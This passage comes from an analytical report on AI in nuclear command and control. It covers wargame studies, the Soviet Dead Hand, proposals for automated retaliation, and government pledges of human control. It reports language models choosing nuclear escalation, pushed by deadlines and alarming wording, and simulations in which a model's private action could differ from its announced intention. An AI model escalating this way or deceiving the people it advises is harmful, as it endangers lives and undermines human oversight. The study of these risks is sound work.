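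The models' choices also depended on details of the question. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. The models were also given two extra sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and the other that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These raised the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, which is harder to defend, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

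### What changed when models faced a deadline

None of the sentences that Jensen and colleagues added gave the models a deadline. Kenneth Payne of King's College London did set deadlines in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

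Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory at that point would win.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's typical highest action | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | Between a nuclear threat to cities and a final warning |
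| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude's typical highest action | Nuclear threat to cities | About the same |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It escalated to a limited nuclear strike or higher in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and in two of them a nuclear strike on the last turn decided the outcome. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war. Payne writes in his main text that it had chosen a lower step both times and that a rule simulating accidents pushed it higher, but several of his footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions in any game.

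These results do not show how a model would behave with eight minutes left before impact. The deadlines limited the number of turns, which reduced a model's chances to recover later, but the model could reason at the same length on each turn as in a game without a deadline. The rules also gave territory to whichever side took the more forceful action, so a losing model had good reason to escalate on the last turn. A president facing incoming missiles may instead have reason to wait, since waiting can preserve the option to retaliate later.

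The games with a deadline also used different stories from those without one. In one story, the models read that the side which struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the text. However, in a deadline scenario that was only about mining rights, GPT-5.2 still escalated to a level between one limited nuclear strike and several. Its highest action in the games without a deadline was a limited strike. This makes it more likely that the deadline itself had some effect, though two games are very little evidence.

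The models' predictions of each other's moves test the Heritage Foundation's proposal more directly. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. The 50-point margin is generous for conventional moves, which are mostly only 10 points apart. The models also failed to predict some of the most dangerous moves. In one deadline game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but just before GPT-5.2 attacked, it still predicted only another threat. Because these opponents were other models, the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would predict a human leader.

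### What the experiments leave open

Neither experiment asked a model to work out from sensor data whether an attack was real. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures what models tend to choose, not whether they choose well. Its format also prevented the models from asking for more information, consulting allies or sending a private message. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

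The fourth premise compares machines with people, but neither experiment includes any people. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. However, about nine in ten human volunteers in the virtual-reality experiment described earlier chose nuclear retaliation, so people may not show restraint either. A fair comparison would give experts and models the same scenarios, including some with false warnings, and repeat them with different wording. The results would apply only to the model versions tested, which companies replace every few months.

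These experiments are more relevant to the advice leaders might receive than to any known plan to automate a launch. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to give the launch decision to any computer. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That is in tension with the Strategic Command testimony he quotes in the same article, which promised to use AI to speed up decision-making. He thinks language models used elsewhere in government are the more immediate risk, because their output could end up in the assessments a president reads. He wants officials to disclose any use of such a model in work that supports nuclear options.

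That risk is greatest when the person asking is under pressure. Staff who believe that the president must use the missiles or lose them may write that into the question. In the benchmark, two alarming sentences were enough to move some models towards nuclear options. Anyone using such a model would need to ask the question in several ways, including one that mentions the option of waiting, but there may be no time for that during an attack.

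### Where the fourth premise holds

Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear systems less risky. These conditions separate two tasks that people often treat as one, though Lin does not apply them to attack warning step by step.

| Condition | Recognising a launch | Judging whether it is a nuclear attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes, if officers check the result | No |
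| Companies do similar work | Partly, in image recognition | No |
| People have time to review the output | A few minutes | A few minutes at most |
| People can test the output against a known answer | Yes, on past launches | Not for real attacks |
| The system still works without the AI | If officers keep the separate sensor displays | If officers can still make the assessment themselves |
| Someone can contain a failure | Yes | Only until a launch |

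Machines may well be more reliable than tired officers at recognising and tracking launches, comparing sensors and matching an object with known satellites or announced tests, as long as people can still see the separate sources. Nobody has shown that machines are as reliable as people at deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way, and they can't be tested on real cases, which is the usual way to show it. The published evidence on using machines to advise a leader on how to respond is discouraging because their answers vary so much between runs and with changes in wording.

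Governments could collect better evidence by running the software alongside the duty officers and recording its judgements without letting them influence any decision. If possible threats arose as often as they did in 1979 and 1980, three years would supply nearly 300 cases. If the software classified none of them as an attack, engineers could be fairly confident that its false-alarm rate on such cases was about 1 per cent or lower. They could still test whether it would recognise a real attack only in simulations.

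## Automatic retaliation and the argument for it

As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union came closer than any other country to letting a machine order nuclear retaliation. In the 1970s and 1980s, its engineers developed a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, in case an American attack killed the leaders before they could give an order. Americans who want an automatic system cite Perimeter as a precedent, although the one they propose could act much earlier, while the attacking missiles were still in the air.

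### How Perimeter worked

The project grew out of a fear of decapitation. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, author of the history *The Dead Hand*, traces that fear to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a collection of interviews for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), records the view of Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee. He said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow.

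Pieced together from several accounts, the steps were roughly these:

1. In a crisis, the Kremlin or the general staff switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as a flash, radiation, ground shocks and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the equipment checked whether the links to the leadership still worked.
4. If the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to duty officers in a deep bunker.
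5. The officers launched command missiles, which broadcast launch codes by radio to every missile that had survived.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, call the system semiautonomous because its last step was left to a person. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, writes that three officers were on duty when it entered service in 1985. According to *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion article in The Citizen, they had a list of three conditions: someone had activated the system, contact with the leaders was lost, and a nuclear strike had taken place. If all three were true, the officers had to authorise the launch.

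The equipment had already checked for explosions and dead communication links, so the officers were a safeguard only if they were willing to doubt the readings. They would have been sealed underground with little other information. But they could have tried another radio channel or waited an hour, which a simple trigger would not do. They would have had some time because the command missiles stood in unusually strong silos. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general formerly responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said these silos could withstand more than twice the minimum pressure he gave for ordinary ones.

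### What the designers and officers said

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) brought the system to public attention in the New York Times. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair argued that what had looked like an ordinary test was a rehearsal, in which the first missile presumably carried the transmitter and the second responded to its signal. He wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically. Other specialists the newspaper consulted thought this unlikely but by no means impossible, according to The Independent.

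A test of that kind can show that a command missile relays an order, but not whether a person or a sensor launched the missile. The best public evidence on that question is the Pentagon's interviews with former Soviet officials, who contradict one another. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the dispute, and Rijmenants (2010) gives a version of Kataev's account on a blog.

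| Witness | Position | What he said about the automatic trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | It exists, but it is off except in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he and his staff designed it | The chief of the general staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | Retired colonel general | The Soviets explored it, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped |
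| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee defence official | Sensors launch the command missiles, but only after a person has activated the system |

Surikov told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that two senior officials had approved his design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it. He said that the trigger "was never realized" and that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told the interviewers nine months earlier that the system was in place.

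Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the failure of his own design. Korobushin may have had reason to exaggerate, since he was explaining to an American why a strike on the Soviet leadership would have been futile, but several other interviewees also said that the trigger was in service. The records of both conversations are summaries from notes, not transcripts.

The safest conclusion is that the Soviet Union had command missiles that people could launch from a protected post. It is uncertain whether sensors alone could ever launch them. Korobushin said there was "no need for anyone to push a button", but this does not fit duty officers' accounts. Popular descriptions of Perimeter as a doomsday machine that was always on and ready to fire are speculation, since none of these four described it that way.

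There is less evidence about Perimeter's current state. Viktor Yesin, chief of staff of Russia's missile forces in the mid-1990s, said in an interview shortly before 2019 that the system was working and that Russia had improved it. In 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern" it already was. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in its report, but the remarks it quoted were about command systems in general. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with President Trump in July 2025, but his remark does not show that the system works. No public source establishes whether the current version needs a human decision after someone switches it on.

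### Assured retaliation as a reason to wait

Supporters argue that an automatic system can make nuclear war less likely. A leader who fears that an attack will make retaliation impossible has a reason to launch on a doubtful warning. If retaliation is certain to follow a real attack, the leader can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Let P be the chance that an alarm is real and q the chance that retaliation would still happen if the leader waited. Launching early achieves something only if the attack is real and retaliation would otherwise fail. It causes a catastrophe if the alarm is false. If all the leader wants is to make sure of retaliation, launching early makes sense only when:

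**P × (1 − q) × R > (1 − P) × W**

R is the value the leader places on retaliating, and W is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The table assumes that the two are equal, which is generous to the case for launching.

| Chance that retaliation survives waiting (q) | How likely the attack must be before launching early makes sense |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | Over 50% |
| 50% | Over 67% |
| 90% | Over 91% |
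| 99% | Over 99% |

In the extreme crisis described earlier, an alarm had a 58 per cent chance of being real. A leader with no hope of retaliating later would launch, but one with an even chance of retaliating later would wait. In reality W is probably much larger than R, which would raise all the thresholds, because retaliation cannot undo an attack, while a mistaken launch could destroy a country that was not under attack.

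The argument is sound, but it does not require a machine, because submarines, protected command posts and Winnefeld's delayed order also raise q. The argument for a machine is strongest for a country that lacks these alternatives, and the Soviet Union was closer to that position than the United States. Burr and Savranskaya note that Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines. Surikov said that knowledgeable officials did not trust Soviet missiles and communications to survive an attack and respond effectively.

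There is little sign that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient. Korobushin, who vouched for the dead hand, also said that his main aim had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. He said radars would confirm an American attack about 14 minutes before impact, an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, less than three minutes would remain, about what a missile needs to fly clear. Surikov said the preferred plan was to strike even earlier, before the United States launched. By contrast, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Russian arsenal, describes a Soviet doctrine of using nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear strike. Perimeter may have been only a backup in case a prompt launch failed.

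Secrecy would also have limited Perimeter's deterrent effect, because the system could deter the United States only if American intelligence found out about it. A secret system could still reassure Soviet leaders. Lowther and McGiffin, the main American supporters of a dead hand, think the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to deter attacks on its leaders. But Korobushin described it to the Pentagon's interviewers only in December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

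The system could also start a war by mistake. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication from the Dead Hand as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear conflict could begin. An earthquake alone should not trigger the system, because it produces no flash or radiation. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could set off every sensor and kill the leaders at the same moment, whether the cause was an American missile, an accident with a Russian warhead or a terrorist bomb. The sensors cannot identify who was responsible, and the command missiles would then transmit launch orders to every surviving missile.

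### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, suggest that the United States may need an automatic system based on artificial intelligence. Their argument can be set out as four premises:

1. New Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time available to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. The president may have six minutes at most to decide.
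2. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that a surprise attack cannot prevent retaliation.
3. The other ways out have serious drawbacks.
4. A computer could detect the attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and order one in time.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejects the first premise. He argues that Russia's gliders are slower than ordinary long-range missiles and that cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades, which broadly agrees with the flight times given earlier. He adds that Russia's new nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, can attack ports and coastal cities but could hardly reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. He thinks Russia designed these weapons to get past American missile defences, as Putin has said openly, and not to strike before the president can respond.

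The second premise is reasonable, but it supports assured retaliation rather than fast retaliation. Submarines at sea can provide assured retaliation as long as an order reaches them.

To support the third premise, Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive an attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to Russia and China so that their leaders had equally little time to decide, in the hope of pushing them into arms control talks. Their objections to the last two are strong. Striking first means starting a nuclear war based on a prediction, and shortening Russia's decision time would make a Russian false alarm more dangerous to Americans.

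Their case against more survivable forces is weaker. They object that this option means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to its weapons. But an automatic launch would not stop warheads already on their way, so if deterrence failed, most of those Americans would die under either plan. The automatic system would save some silo missiles and make sure that an order went out, and those are the benefits to set against its risks.

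On the fourth premise, O'Brien doubts that a computer could handle the information it would receive. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that became the world's best player of the board game Go. O'Brien points out that nobody disputes where the pieces are in that game, whereas he expects a nuclear crisis to produce the false and missing data described earlier. He admits that people would struggle with such data too. But if engineers made the program tolerant enough to ignore strange or missing data, it is unclear why it would do better than the officers it replaced. He also argues that only a person can be held accountable for such a decision.

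O'Brien wants AI to help with intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a naval base known for storing warheads, and others of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. Software that matched the photographs in time might have given President Kennedy better information without making any decision for him.

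Lowther and McGiffin are more cautious than their title suggests. They write that AI is "no panacea" and might ease the shortage of time only slightly. They also write that whether the United States builds such a system is not their primary concern.

### The version with two modes

They made a more definite proposal about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, also for War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible enemy first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch.

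The rehearsals are a good idea with or without automation. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so they would have to learn on the job during a real attack. A president who had thought through the options in peacetime would need less explanation in an emergency.

They also say that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, but this is hard to accept for automatic mode. The president would have decided in advance what to do in each imagined scenario, but the software would decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled. A real attack would probably differ from all of them, and the plan for the closest match might be to destroy cities when the president would have chosen to attack only military bases.

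As a safeguard, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before data moved forward, and a person would step in if they did not. This would help with errors the algorithms did not share, but it would send the most confusing cases back to people, who would have even less time to resolve them.

The timing of the switch to automatic mode is also a problem. A president is hardest to reach in a surprise attack during calm times, when the system would be in manual mode. In a crisis, the president is more likely to be near a secure phone and to know the options already. Under the schedule used earlier, that raises the time to decide about a Russian attack on the silos from 11.5 minutes to 17.5. Automatic mode would therefore be on in a crisis, when the president has more time and false alarms are easiest to believe.

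Other specialists have answered less bluntly than O'Brien. Lowther and McGiffin quote Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who favour a conservative use of AI in nuclear command and want to debate its technical merits instead of dismissing the idea as crazy. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable. But they write, in a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making," and they insist on a human in the loop for targeting and using nuclear weapons.

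### After the explosions or before them

The name "dead hand" is used for two very different systems. Perimeter, by most accounts, acts only after it detects explosions and loses contact with the leaders. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode can act on a warning, and they acknowledged in 2019 that their system would be far more than a dead man's switch.

| | Acts after explosions and loss of leaders | Acts on warning |
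| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence it needs | Nuclear explosions at home and dead links | Signs of missiles in flight |
| If the leaders are alive and in contact | They decide | The machine can still act first |
| Silo missiles it could use | Only those that survive | Nearly all, if it acts in time |
| The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 | Could not have met its conditions, since nothing exploded | Might have set it off |
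| Effect on the shortage of decision time | Adds no minutes, but removes one reason to hurry | Meets the deadline by removing the decision |

Only a machine that acts on warning directly addresses a shortage of decision time. If a submarine-launched missile will hit Washington in ten minutes and the president needs 11 to get ready, a system that waits for explosions gives the president no extra time. It does allow retaliation even if the president fails to decide, so it addresses decapitation, but it does nothing to save silo missiles that the attack is about to destroy.

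A machine that acts on warning can meet either deadline, but it must rely on a kind of evidence that has repeatedly been wrong. Evidence for Perimeter therefore does not support Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. Even if the Soviet system worked perfectly for decades, it was built to respond to an event that never happened, and nobody knows how often a machine that launched on warning would have fired by mistake.

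### Advance orders to people

Governments have also prepared for decapitation by giving people orders in advance. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised certain military commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from him, and in 1959 he approved detailed instructions.

Unlike Perimeter, advance delegation can help when the deadline is short as well as when the president is dead, because a commander may be able to act while the president is still out of reach. A commander can also notice things that no designer expected and hold back, and, unlike a sensor, can refuse an order that makes no sense. The danger is that more people can start a nuclear war, through bad judgement, a misunderstanding or a deliberate decision to exceed their orders, which a sensor cannot make. Eisenhower himself worried that an officer further down the chain might do something foolish.

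Britain relies on identical letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander is to open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state and killed the prime minister and any deputy chosen to decide instead. The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

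The letters work because nobody has to act on them quickly. The crew of a submarine hidden at sea can spend days listening for signs of life from home, so a broken radio or a false alarm is much less likely to cause a war. The letters would not save missiles in silos from an attack, but Britain has none. An enemy also cannot know what the prime minister wrote, so it has to allow for retaliation even if the letters rule it out.

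O'Brien suggests that American submarines could simply carry such a letter, alongside simpler measures such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can stay up longer by refuelling in flight. The letter would be more complicated than he implies, because British crews can launch without a code from London, while American crews need one that comes with the launch order. Putting those codes on board would help ensure retaliation but weaken the protection against an unauthorised launch. Perimeter has the same always/never problem, since its command missiles had to carry the launch codes for the whole force.

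### North Korea's law

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces that seems to promise automatic retaliation. Article 3 puts the weapons under the sole command of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. Under the same article, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The targets are to include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

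That article does not mention computers, sensors or artificial intelligence. "Automatically" could describe a machine, but it could just as easily mean that officers have standing orders to fire without waiting for Kim. The article also leaves open who judges that the command system is in danger, how that person would know, and how the order would reach the missile units.

The threshold is lower than the one in most accounts of Perimeter. The command system only has to be in danger, not destroyed, and the attack does not have to be nuclear. A conventional strike on a headquarters in Pyongyang might be enough. Another article permits nuclear use when an attack on the leadership, nuclear or not, appears imminent.

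North Korea has better reasons than most countries to want such a threat. By the earlier calculations, the time its leader has to decide could be negative, and South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. Standing orders would deal with this, but Kim would have to trust his officers with weapons they might use without his permission. A dictator might prefer a machine for that reason. But a machine that treated a lost connection as a sign of attack would be very dangerous in a country with unreliable communications. The vague wording may suit the government best, because it can deter an attack on Kim without revealing whether an automatic system exists.

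### Whether automation makes threats more believable

A country might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that he must swerve to avoid a crash. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer that launches without weighing the consequences might make the threat more believable.

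Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the first version, he made no explicit nuclear threat. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In the third, he made the same threat but said that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically. In the second and third versions, participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

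The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Everyone read the vague threat and then one of the two nuclear threats. After the vague threat, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for using missiles or aircraft fell from 54 per cent to 45 per cent.

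Automation added to this effect. People who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Of those who read about the automatic system, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

The wording may have helped, because one sentence stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

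In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read all three versions, with the milder wording.

| Average response of the members of Parliament | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
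| Chance of accidental use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to how likely the politicians thought a nuclear strike was, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a difference of roughly ten people in a group of that size. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

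*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the results as showing that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly found both effects. The second clearly found only the effect on credibility, and the third only the effect on willingness to back down. The evidence that automation has some effect is fairly good, but the size and mechanism of that effect are uncertain.

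The experiments also do not test Lowther and McGiffin's claim that an automatic system would deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Participants decided whether to help an ally with conventional weapons, and Russia was the aggressor. The Russian system in the story acted as soon as it detected missiles or aircraft, so it had little in common with one that waits until explosions have occurred and leaders have been killed.

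Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building anything like this, but they warn that governments may be tempted to, because an automated threat could help them take territory as well as defend their own. They also found that, compared with a vague threat, explicit nuclear threats made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to raise military spending. But that reaction may take years to hurt the country making the threat, while any gain would come during the crisis.

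In a real crisis the effect might be smaller, because the target would have to believe that the automatic system was switched on and that nobody could stop it. Intelligence agencies confirmed this for participants, but a real government would find it very hard to verify. A country could announce an automatic system but secretly keep a person in charge or a way to cancel the launch. Its opponents would have reason to suspect this, and the most convincing way to prove them wrong would be to give up the ability to stop a mistaken launch.

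## What human control means when only minutes remain

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that people, not machines, will control nuclear weapons. A president who had one minute to approve a computer's conclusion would satisfy most of these promises. None of the promises sets a minimum time for the decision or specifies what the person must know before making it.

### What governments have promised

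The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. General Cotton repeated it to the Senate in March 2025, promising, as Hays records, to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the officers who assess a warning. But the policy does not define "critical", and a duty officer would still be in the loop even if they accepted every machine assessment without looking at the data.

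Congress adopted a narrower position in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. It declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and named three areas: how the weapons work, how crews check that a message comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. All three come late in the process, so software could judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response without affecting them. The section is also a statement of policy, and it uses "should" rather than the stronger "must".

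In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that this was a valuable first step but much work remained. The statement covers only the decision, which a leader could claim to have made in advance. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would work that way, and it is debatable whether a person would then have "decided" to use nuclear weapons. The American policy leaves less room for debate because it also requires human involvement in carrying out the decision.

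France and Britain have a policy much like the American one. They promise "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, whether or not it uses AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they put this into practice.

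| Commitment | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US policy, 2022 and 2025 | A launch with no human step; arguably also an attack assessment that no person has handled | How much the person must check, and in what time |
| Section 1638 | AI that weakens safeguards on weapons, messages or the carrying out of orders | Warning, assessment and advice to the president |
| US–China statement, 2024 | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | Every other step, and perhaps decisions made in advance |
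| French and British policy | Much the same as US policy | Much the same as US policy |
| Resolution 80/23 | Any part of the command system without human control and oversight | What counts as control; the resolution is not legally binding |

The Assembly also expressed concern that AI could shorten the time for action and response, the opposite of what supporters of faster software expect.

### The vote and what followed

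Mexico proposed the resolution. On 1 December 2025, 118 countries voted for it, nine voted against and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The nine included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. The committee vote had been almost the same, 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, notes in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

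The Assembly's resolution welcomed the promises of four governments, but three of them voted against it. Their reasons are unclear. The United States complained about "creating a global governance regime" for AI, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, that complaint concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. The three governments may have objected that the resolution they had been welcomed in was wider in scope than their promises, which cover human control only for critical actions. They may also have disliked its request to report on how they keep those promises, or its opening statement that disarmament is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war.

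Diplomacy in 2026 added few binding commitments. The companion resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. The conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed text on AI or any other subject.

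Resolution 80/23 put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. During that session an Indian delegate said machines should never have ultimate authority over a launch, according to Indian Defense News' *India Urges Legally Binding Nuclear Disarmament Framework At UN* (2026). The phrase "ultimate authority" again leaves open whether machines may handle the earlier steps. In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further and named early-warning systems among their concerns. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the UN effort as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

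Meanwhile, AI is spreading through the organisations that made the promises. In the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. This need not contradict Scharre and Depp's view that nuclear AI was becoming a lower priority, because the command does much analysis outside the certified nuclear system. Kimball worries that speed could weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

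### Authority, information and time

A person who approves a machine's conclusion controls the outcome only if they would have rejected the conclusion had it been wrong. To do that, they need the authority to say no, some information that does not come from the machine, and enough time to check the conclusion against that information.

In the American system, the president can order a launch but hears a summary of the warning that others have prepared, while the officers at NORAD can compare sensors but cannot order or forbid a launch. If software took over the officers' assessment and the president still made the decision, the US–China promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons would be intact, even though no human would have checked the warning against the sensors.

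Two or three minutes can be enough to judge a warning. In June 1980, officers recognised a false warning in about that time because they could compare it with the sensor data. A president with the same three minutes but only a computer's verdict could accept or reject it, but would have no basis for choosing.

Human control also depends on what happens if nobody answers. Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can stop it. When an operator has hours, the two arrangements may work in nearly the same way. If only three minutes remain and nobody can reach the president, a launch is blocked under the first arrangement but can go ahead under the second.

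How much an approval is worth can be calculated. Let P be the chance that an alarm is real before anyone reviews it, and let a be the share of false alarms that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves every real alarm, the chance that an approved alarm is real is:

**P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × a)**

The table uses the two crisis situations described earlier, one in which an alarm had a 12 per cent chance of being real and one in which it had a 58 per cent chance.

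| False alarms the reviewer approves | Approved alarm is real, crisis | Approved alarm is real, extreme crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 12% | 58% |
| 65% | 17% | 68% |
| 10% | 58% | 93% |
| 1% | 93% | 99% |

The reviewer in the first row of the table has full legal authority but adds no protection against false alarms. On an organisation chart, that reviewer looks the same as the one in the last row. The share of false alarms that people approve is therefore a better measure of control than whether a person is present, and experiments can estimate it.

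### How people treat a machine's advice

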